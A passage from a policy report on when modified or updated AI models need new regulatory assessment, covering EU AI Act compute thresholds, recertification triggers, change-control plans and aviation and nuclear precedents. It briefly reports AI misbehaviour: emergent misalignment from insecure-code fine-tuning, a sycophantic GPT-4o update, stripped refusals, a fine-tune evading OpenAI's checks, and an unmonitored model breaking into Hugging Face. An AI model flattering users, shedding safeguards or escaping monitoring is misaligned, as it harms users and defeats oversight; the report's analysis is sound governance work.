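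For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for counting a modified version as a new model is 10^25 FLOP. A hospital that fine-tunes the original model with 10^22 FLOP uses 0.033% of its training compute, or a thousandth of the threshold. The Commission's worked example uses a chip that performs about 150 trillion operations a second in practice. On 1,000 such chips, the hospital's run would take about 18 hours, and reaching the threshold would take just over two years.

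The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. If a modifier trains the whole model further on *d* tokens, its share of the original compute is 6*Pd* / 6*PD* = *d*/*D*, and the model's size cancels out. In effect, a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. If the model in the example had 100 billion parameters, its developer would have used about 50 trillion tokens. The threshold would be nearly 17 trillion tokens, and the hospital's fine-tune would use about 17 billion.

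This is a reasonable measure of how much new material a model has learned from, but a poor one of how much its behaviour has changed. In the experiments with insecure code, a little fine-tuning made some models broadly misaligned. Cheap changes can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most methods of improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

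The threshold is only an indication, so the European Commission could in principle treat a much smaller modification as significant, but its published answers to common questions suggest that it won't. In April 2026 those answers still included the one-third threshold. In them, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

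A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used must instead take a third of a fixed threshold as its cutoff. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's 10^25. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 above which a model normally counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. In the example, the cutoff would fall by two-thirds, so a developer that doesn't disclose its compute can make the rule stricter for its customers.

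A modifier whose model counts as new must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter safety duties.

### The developer's own updates

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that none of this applies to the original developer. If the developer, or someone acting for it, does the work, the Commission counts everything after the start of the main pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. It does so because developers distil, merge and compress their models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. On this approach, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would not have created a new model.

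Under the EU's broad definition of a model, the developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions. The EU can use a broad definition because it issues no certificate for the model. A regulator that did issue one would need a narrower definition, because otherwise a single certificate would cover years of retraining.

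The rule also leaves some doubt about who counts as the modifier. If the hospital uses the developer's online fine-tuning service, the hospital chooses the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases one by one, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If it is, the developer might have to answer for thousands of tuned versions it never chose to make.

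### Adding compute in stages

A company could also pass one third of the original compute in small steps. If it added 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model every three months, each step would be only 10% of the original compute, but the total after a year would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines leave open whether such steps count together, although EU law adds up training compute in other contexts. The question is harder still if four firms each add 10% and pass the model on, because the total is again 40% but no single firm has used a third.

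A similar gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so under the one-third figure the second company is not a provider. The Commission could still argue that entering the systemic-risk class is a significant change.

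In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, either in one round or cumulatively. They wrote the proposal for an American executive order that has since been revoked, but the arithmetic applies anywhere. Test loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text, varied by about 1% by chance in the data they used, so only a fall of about 2% is reliably an improvement. Under the standard relationship between compute and loss, such a fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

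Under this rule, the example's threshold would drop to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company adding compute every quarter would cross it at the second step. The hospital would still use only 1/450 of that compute. Adding up the stages closes a loophole, but test loss does not measure whether a model has become more willing to deceive people or help an attacker.

The modification test does not apply to distillation, because the smaller "student" is a separate model with its own compute total. Under the Commission's method, that total includes the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute that trained the "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos report that a student can be about ten times smaller than its teacher, and they want regulators to allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as if it had used 3 ×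 10^25.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

For high-risk systems, the test in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 depends on the effect of a change, regardless of how much compute it took. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

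Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment do not require a new one. When a new assessment is required, the provider need not repeat every test, because general EU product guidance lets it keep results for anything the change has not affected. The new assessment can therefore work much like an extension of a vehicle's approval.

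Article 25 settles who is responsible. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists three ways in which another company can take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to one.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

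A company can do the last of these without changing the model's weights. An employer that writes a prompt template to make a general chatbot rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the rules for models, the same legal effect would take 10^25 FLOP.

CERRE applies the definition to a hiring tool. A retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The purpose, data and functions have all changed, so unless the vendor planned for these changes in its assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

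CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. Applying the definition gives these provisional answers:

| Change to the hiring tool | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Probably, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Retailer | Not if the vendor planned for retraining and the results stay within its limits |
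| Changing how much each criterion counts, and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's settings | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| Replacing the underlying language model | Vendor | Probably, if accuracy changes a lot and the first assessment did not cover the swap |

The wider use is the hardest to decide. Screening applicants for shop assistant jobs and for accountant jobs falls under the same listed high-risk use, and the Act does not specify how much a tool's purpose can change within one. Even retraining that looks routine might make the tool less accurate for older applicants or for women, which would affect its compliance. The new settings could have the same result without any change to the code or training data.

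The two sets of rules can lead to different results when the model is swapped. If the new version comes from the same developer and the same pre-training run, the Commission regards it as the same model, but the hiring tool built on it may still be a new system.

In all four cases, the answer depends on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. A vendor that assessed the tool for all jobs, yearly retraining and a wide range of settings would do more testing at the start and less later. A vendor with a narrow assessment would save money but leave more of its customers at risk of accidentally becoming providers, who would have to assess a system they did not build. The vendor must give these customers information and technical access, but the Act doesn't appear to require customers to tell the vendor about the change.

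CERRE wants to keep routine updates outside the definition so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. As a possible safeguard, it suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have together become substantial, though it warns that this would raise companies' costs.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared since. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft the Commission published in May covers only which systems are high-risk. There is some time left, because the EU has postponed the rules for employment systems.

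Guidelines will not help much with general-purpose assistants and agents. The definition compares a changed system with the version its provider assessed, and most assistants have never had such an assessment. The bank in the earlier example could raise its agent's payment limit tenfold without meeting either EU test, because it has not retrained the model and a payment agent is not on the high-risk list.

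### Modified models in American law

Unlike the EU guidelines, California's current law on frontier AI can impose new duties when a developer updates its own model. The developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law does not define that phrase. The law also counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10^22 FLOP seems to have no duties, because the law covers only developers that use the threshold amount of compute themselves.

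SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modifiers more explicitly. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. This fixed compute threshold was 30% of the original compute for the smallest covered models, close to the Commission's third, but 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

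The bill called lesser modifications "covered model derivatives", a term that included exact copies, copies with less fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives, whoever made them, did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the bill left a gap, because fine-tuning would apparently not have counted towards the threshold if the original model was below 10^26 FLOP.

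The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

### Other places to draw the line

A good test for modified models would track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to evade and not catch too many people. Williams and colleagues compare a long list of candidates, and none meets all four conditions. These are the main ones:

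| Test | Advantage | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, such as removing safeguards, and a modifier can stop just below the line |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure, and more precise than the type of change | Misses small harmful datasets and every change other than fine-tuning |
| Kind of data, such as material on biological weapons | Aims at a specific danger | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
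| Gain in capability | Closer to the actual risk | Someone must test the model after changing it |
| Broken safety case | Asks whether the original reasons for thinking the model safe still hold | Needs a safety case to begin with, and tests after the change |

The tests that are easy to apply are poor guides to risk. The tests that are better guides can be applied only after a company has modified the model, so the company could not know in advance whether the law would cover its project.

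Aviation regulators match their review to the size of the change. A firm that wants to fit new wingtips to another company's certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and must show how the part affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes get a lighter review, while a fundamental redesign of the flight control software may require a new certificate. But few firms redesign aircraft, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face alone. A regulator could not examine a safety case for each.

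Williams and colleagues therefore suggest combining tests. Their scheme would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already covers, and who either knowingly alter its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think their change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. The compute limit might start at 10% of the threshold for covering original models, or 10^24 FLOP if that threshold were 10^25.

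Modifiers in scope would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level, for example because the original safety case still held, or that they had dealt with the increase. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and introduce these duties for modifiers only if harm from modified models continued.

The scheme would catch anyone who deliberately strips out a model's refusals, however little compute that takes, which makes it a considerable improvement on the one-third rule. It would probably miss an honest firm that accidentally makes a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad code, because the firm did not deliberately change the safeguards and had no reason to expect trouble, and a firm that never tests its model is less likely to find one. Requiring every modifier to run a short standard test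 would catch some of these cases.

### Who answers for modified open weights?

The developer of a hosted model can refuse certain training data, limit the amount of fine-tuning and cut off anyone who removes the safeguards. These controls are not perfect. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got past OpenAI's checks on their data and used its service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions.

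Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do almost none of this, so it has to consider likely changes before release. Under the one-third rule, the Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of many smaller changes. It would then have to consider changes like the hospital's fine-tune when assessing the original model.

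Some changes are easy to predict. Researchers have cheaply removed open models' trained refusals while keeping most of their abilities, so a developer can do the same to its own model and test the result. It can also fine-tune the model on specialist data and connect it to agent software. If the model still can't help anyone make a pathogen once its refusals are gone, it matters much less who removes them later. In that case, Williams and colleagues would consider exempting modifiers from the duties that apply when safeguards are altered.

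A regulator could set a budget for these tests, such as 1% of the original compute. For the example model, that would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 times what the hospital used. The developer would also need a margin for future techniques, because it cannot withdraw the weights when one appears. A model might therefore pass an assessment with hosted access but fail it with open weights.

The developer still could not test the hospital's version, because it does not have the hospital's records, so only the hospital can. The EU's rules for models do not require the hospital to do this, but the rules for systems will require an assessment if the fine-tuned model is part of a high-risk medical device. This is a fair division of the work if the developer gives the hospital enough information to know what to test. For uses outside the high-risk list, no one has to test the modified version.

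Provider duties in EU law largely don't apply to private users, because a provider is someone who supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who modifies a model and keeps it at home therefore has no such duties, even above the one-third threshold. If the hobbyist puts the new version on a public site, any duties fall on the hobbyist, not the site.

Courts could order a careless modifier or developer to pay for harm, but the victim would have to prove which of them caused it. Records would make the cause easier to prove. EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied each product and which business bought it, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could record which model they started from and what they changed. After a serious incident, a regulator could find out whether the fault lay in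 the original weights and, if so, warn others who had built on them.

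## What should trigger a new assessment?

Suppose a regulator certifies a model in January. By June, the developer has retrained it, a bank has given it access to customers' accounts, and a university has published a new way around its safeguards. Any of these changes could make the January findings unreliable, but only the retraining changed the weights. None of them necessarily produces what the law counts as a new model, so the regulator needs another way to decide when the model should be tested again.

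A recertification trigger is a change, event or date that requires a new assessment. A scheme needs several triggers, because each one misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Retraining, fine-tuning, merging and compression | New instructions, tools or token budgets | The developer or host, or anyone who holds both files |
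| Measured capability gain | A dangerous ability, whatever produced it | Abilities nobody tested, and worse behaviour without greater ability | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer |
| New tools or permissions | An agent that gains access to payments or the web | A different model behind the same permissions | The organisation using the model, and sometimes the host |
| New class of use | A general assistant that starts ranking job applicants | A riskier way of doing the same job | The organisation using the model, if managers know what staff do |
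| Wider scale | Rare errors that become frequent, and many firms' dependence on one version | Severe harm by a single user | The host, except for downloaded models |
| Incident | Failures nobody predicted | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Users, victims and the developer's monitors |
| New knowledge | Old test results that now look wrong | Discoveries that people keep secret | Researchers, attackers and other developers |
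| Passing of time | Gradual changes that set off no other trigger | Sudden changes between reviews | Everyone |

New weights are the easiest trigger to enforce, because comparing two files shows definitively whether the weights have changed. A developer could register a digital fingerprint of each version it puts into service, much as carmakers assign identification numbers to software that affects a vehicle's approval. But nearly all retraining changes the file, and most retraining is harmless, so a new file justifies a quick test more often than a full review.

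A trigger based on measured gains in capability would track the danger more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 that the unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. A regulator could likewise take precautions on early evidence and then order a full assessment. This trigger would have missed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, though, because the update didn't make the model more dangerous in any way the tests measured.

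Incidents can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone is monitoring the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring system samples every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, but it increases the computing needed by about 20%. A smaller developer might not pay for that unless its certificate required it.

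New knowledge can undermine a certificate even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better scaffolding or prompting may later reveal more capabilities. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. A regulator could include such a list in every certificate. For example, a certificate might rest on testers' failure to complete a simulated attack with 50 million tokens. If university researchers then completed it with the same number of tokens using a new technique, the regulator would know which finding to reopen.

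Developers see few of the changes made in a deployment. CERRE sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation. The organisational layer is easy to overlook. If the bank moves the clerk who approves payments to another department, the agent, its tools and its payment limit stay the same, but nobody is left to catch the agent's mistakes. Only the bank is likely to know, so its licence should require it to report such changes.

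A fixed date triggers a new assessment even when nobody reports anything, but the interval is hard to choose. Anthropic's first safety policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But models now improve faster. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR has measured, a model that its developer keeps at the frontier could more than triple its time horizon between six-monthly reviews.

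### Update duties in Europe and at the leading developers

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains most of these triggers. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the Commission a report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include:

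- Further training, extra tools or more computing per task has materially changed the model's abilities or behaviour.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong, or test methods have improved materially.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update in some cases, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

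OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the code and California's law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company will revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023. In September, OpenAI said developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would place a trigger within training, long before an update is finished.

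Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates its main risk reviews from product releases. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed.
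- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from serious misalignment or from automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

Reviewing similar models together saves work, and regular reports can reveal the combined effect of several releases. But the rule for public models depends on capability, so an update that made a model less honest but no more capable could go months before a risk report covered it, although Anthropic also publishes system cards for new models.

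Google DeepMind has moved from fixed testing intervals to a judgement about each version. Under its 2024 framework, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0, from September 2025, calls for a further risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. METR compared 12 companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found that all but three, those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, addressed the timing or frequency of tests.

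All these rules rely on words such as "material" or "significant", and the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. Under the code, the Commission can at least question that judgement later. Under a certificate for AI models, the regulator could make the judgement from the start, as it does in European vehicle approval, but only if it could quickly sort a large number of updates.

A recertification rule would also need to define when an update begins. CERRE points out that developers often send some users' requests to a new version and compare its answers with those of the current one. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It is unclear how this applies to general-purpose models. A version that answers real customers should count as in use, perhaps with an exception for small trials with volunteers.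 Otherwise, a developer could serve millions of people with a version that was officially still a test.

### Sorting 50 updates

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer makes 50 updates a year to an approved model and that 2% of them are material, meaning that they change the risk enough to need a full review. A quick automated test catches 90% of the material updates and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, the year looks like this:

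| | Material | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Flagged for full review | 0.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Released after the quick test alone | 0.1 | 44.1 | 44.2 |

The regulator would do 5.8 full reviews a year instead of 50, and would miss one material update every ten years. If a full review took three weeks, the annual work would fall from 150 weeks to about 17, even though only about one in six flagged updates would turn out to be material.

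The result depends on the assumptions. If 10% of updates were material, the regulator would do nine full reviews a year and miss one material update every two years. With 100 approved models and the original figures, it would miss ten material updates a year in total. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm from the missed updates, which could range from somewhat ruder chatbot replies to a disastrous attack on power grids before the next review.

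The 90% figure is the hardest to verify. Inspectors could fully review a random sample of the updates that passed, but in this example only one in 442 would be material. If they checked two a year, they would take more than 200 years, on average, to find one. It would be quicker to fine-tune private copies of the model on insecure code or reckless medical advice, then count how many of these deliberately bad updates the quick test flagged. Inspectors would need many kinds of bad update, because a test with no questions about flattery, for example, will miss updates that make the model flatter users.

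OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests, which OpenAI says it needs to keep up with more frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check that the automated tests still work. A regulator could do the same but keep some test questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law offers a way to avoid some reviews altogether. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a device together with a predetermined change plan, which lists future changes and sets tests and limits for them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts, shown here for an imaginary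 ward monitor that warns nurses when a patient gets worse:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | A specific list of planned modifications | Retrain the monitor every three months to reduce false alarms |
| Test protocol | The data, training method, tests, pass marks and procedure for releasing the update | Catch at least as many emergencies as before, in every age group |
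| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the tests control the risks | Nurses may trust a quieter alarm more, so a missed emergency could do more harm |

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained monitor that raises fewer false alarms, but only if it passes every test.

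A change outside the agreed plan may need a new application. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA imagined software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Reducing its false alarms could fall within the plan. Adding a claim that it can predict instability 15 minutes ahead would need a new review, because doctors would use such a warning differently.

The plan does not replace the manufacturer's other duties. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

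The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider specifies in advance, though only for high-risk systems that keep learning. A frontier model is harder to plan for than a ward monitor because it has no single purpose to test. A plan could still cover narrow changes, such as compressing the model, adding blocked phrases to a filter, or retraining the hospital's adapter on new scans. The plan should exclude new tools and any large gain in capability.

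Retraining needs particular care because the same procedure can produce a good model on one run and a bad one on the next. Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that states the required performance, how often a run may fall short, and who chose those limits. It also gives the number of runs, including discarded ones, and an upper bound on the failure rate. A regulator could use the card to decide whether a training procedure belongs in a change plan. The regulator should still require a test of each model the procedure produces, because even a procedure with a low failure rate can supply a hospital with a bad model.

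The change plan also needs to account for connected systems, since even an update declared in advance can disrupt them, as with the hospital's risk scorer and ward monitor. The plan could require the vendor to give customers each new version a few weeks early for testing.

### How the 737 changed in steps

Under the changed product rule in American aviation, a modified aircraft must in principle meet the safety standards in force when its maker applies to change the design. The main exceptions let the maker use older standards if the change is not significant, for areas that the change does not affect, or where the latest standards would add little safety or be impractical.

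A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its original certification. The FAA must also consider earlier relevant design changes. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reinvestigate almost the whole aircraft, the maker needs a new type certificate.

Boeing obtained the first certificate for its 737 in 1967. Over the next 50 years, it lengthened the aircraft, redesigned the wing and fitted several generations of engines, amending the same certificate each time. In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as another amendment. Much of the aircraft had to meet recent standards, but Boeing could keep some older features, including a crew-alerting system that did not meet all the latest rules.

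The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could move the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time.

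FAA flight test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The changed product rule already required the FAA to consider earlier changes, but this general requirement was not enough. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once and most pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators recommended that authorities evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. For an AI agent, this would mean testing the new weights with the tools, permissions and staff that customers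 actually have.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a modest update. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly it without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed that training. An AI developer might prefer to call a new model an update if that meant a faster review. Triggers for a new assessment should therefore depend on what has changed, whatever name or version number the developer uses.

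### Measuring from the baseline version

A numerical limit can fail in the same way if testers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a model needs a full assessment if an update raises its score on a hacking test by more than 5%. The developer releases ten updates, each raising the score by 3%. No update triggers an assessment, but together they raise the score by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

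The regulator should compare each update with the baseline, the last version it fully assessed. After two updates, the score would be 6.1% above the baseline (1.03^2 ≈ 1.061), so the developer would need a full assessment. If the model passed, that version would become the new baseline. Ten updates would then lead to five full assessments.

Only a full assessment should move the baseline. If every quick test moved it, the developer could again climb by 3% at a time. A model could still become dangerous gradually over several full assessments, so each one should also check the model against a fixed limit, such as the ability to complete a particular simulated attack.

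Testers should run both versions on the same test, because a higher score on a new test may mean only that the test is easier. The developer would therefore have to keep the baseline's weights, filters and settings. Comparing versions that are further apart also makes it easier to tell real change from random variation. If repeated runs of one model often differ by 2%, a 3% change between versions could easily be chance, but a 34% change could not.

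The comparison should also combine changes to different parts of the system. A developer might improve the weights slightly, double the token budget and add web access, while keeping each change below its own limit. Testers should therefore use the most powerful combination that customers can get.

US medical device law contains a version of this principle. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under that plan. A series of planned updates therefore cannot lower the standard for the next device.

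### Urgent fixes and rollback

A developer that finds a serious security flaw should not have to leave it open for three weeks while a regulator reviews the repair. A scheme could allow an emergency update and require the full review afterwards. To prevent abuse, the exception should cover only changes that reduce risk, such as a stricter filter, fewer permissions or a return to an approved version. The developer might have to run the quick test before release, tell the regulator within 24 hours and submit the full evidence within 30 days. If it missed the 30-day deadline, permission for the emergency version would expire.

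Even a safety fix can do harm, as when Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a hospital, a stricter filter might block a doctor's question about a high but legitimate dose of morphine. The quick test should therefore include ordinary requests that the model must still answer.

The 737 MAX also shows the danger of a weak temporary measure. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the problem, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months later, before the software was ready. An emergency measure should work even if users are tired or have not read the notice. For an AI agent that makes dangerous payments, removing its access to the account is safer than emailing customers a warning.

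Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is often the fastest repair. But the developer must have kept the complete earlier system, including its instructions and filters, because the old weights may behave differently with new ones. Customers' software must also still work with that version. The earlier version may contain a flaw that the update fixed, so the developer should check it against everything people have learned since its approval.

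The hospital cannot roll back a hosted model unless the developer offers the old version. The hospital's contract could let it stay on a tested version for a fixed period after each update, perhaps 90 days, unless that version proved unsafe. Supporting several versions costs the developer money and gives attackers more targets, so the period has to be limited. With downloaded weights, the hospital can keep the old version for as long as it likes, even if that version proves unsafe.

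### What happens to users when an approval lapses?

If an approval lapses because the developer filed its renewal late, nothing has become more dangerous overnight. Switching off the hospital's dose adviser at midnight might do more harm than letting it run for another month. A newly discovered attack is a different matter. The consequences should therefore depend on why the approval lapsed:

| Reason | Existing users | New users |
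|---|---|---|
| Late renewal, with no known problem | Continue for a fixed period | Wait for the renewal |
| An update exceeds its limits | Return to the baseline version | Receive the baseline version |
| Someone finds a flaw in one feature | Continue with that feature switched off | Wait, or start without the feature |
| Continued use could cause severe harm | Stop and use a backup | Wait for a new assessment |

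Vehicle law often makes a similar distinction between new and existing products. When a type of car loses its approval, sales of new ones stop, but owners do not automatically have to stop driving the cars they already have.

Hosted AI gives regulators more options, because a developer can reduce what a model does without switching it off. The bank's agent could go back to drafting payments for a clerk to approve. This would be slower, and the bank would need enough clerks, so its licence should require it to practise the change before an emergency. A hospital might keep a second approved model ready, although this would be a poor backup if it shared the first model's flaw.

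Regulators should also limit how long a temporary permission can last. If thousands of companies depend on a model, each will ask for more time, and the regulator may keep extending the deadline. A published end date would give companies a reason to prepare. The regulator could still grant an extension to a hospital with no safe alternative if a doctor checked every dose.

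## How would a combined scheme work?

Certifying models and licensing their uses saves work only if the licensing regulator can rely on the certifying regulator's findings. American aviation has worked this way for decades, and US nuclear rules set out the principle in unusual detail.

### Aircraft and reactors

An American airliner needs four approvals before it can carry paying passengers. The FAA approves the design with a type certificate and the factory with a production certificate, which involves an audit of the maker's quality system (FAA, *Production Certificates*). Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs its own certificate under a separate part of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Certification*).

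Each approval makes the next one easier to get. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate qualifies "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect it. If the factory has no such certificate, the FAA must inspect every aircraft. When an aircraft is sold, its airworthiness certificate passes to the new owner, but it stays valid only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

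Staff who oversee deployments can also help with type approval. The National Research Council's *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* (1998) describes how the FAA officials who oversee airlines help assess a new design, so that somebody asks early whether airlines will be able to operate and maintain it. Bank and hospital supervisors could do the same for AI by telling a model's examiners which findings they will need later.

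The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. A company that wants to build the reactor refers to the certified design and submits evidence about its site, such as the risk of earthquakes and flooding. Under eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications*, the NRC must "treat as resolved" whatever it settled in the design certification when it decides on the licence. Opponents of a plant therefore can't normally reopen an argument about the reactor's cooling system that the NRC settled when it certified the design.

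The rule has exceptions, and they differ in who can use them:

- The NRC can change the certified design on any of seven grounds, which include a material error, a need to protect the public adequately, and a large safety gain that justifies its cost. It must invite public comment, and the change normally applies to every plant using the design.
- The NRC can order a change to the certified part of a single plant only in special circumstances, and only to secure adequate protection or compliance with the rules in force when it certified the design. It must also consider whether making one plant different would itself reduce safety.
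- A plant's owner can ask for an exemption from part of the certified design. The owner can often alter other parts of the plant without permission, but must keep records for inspectors.

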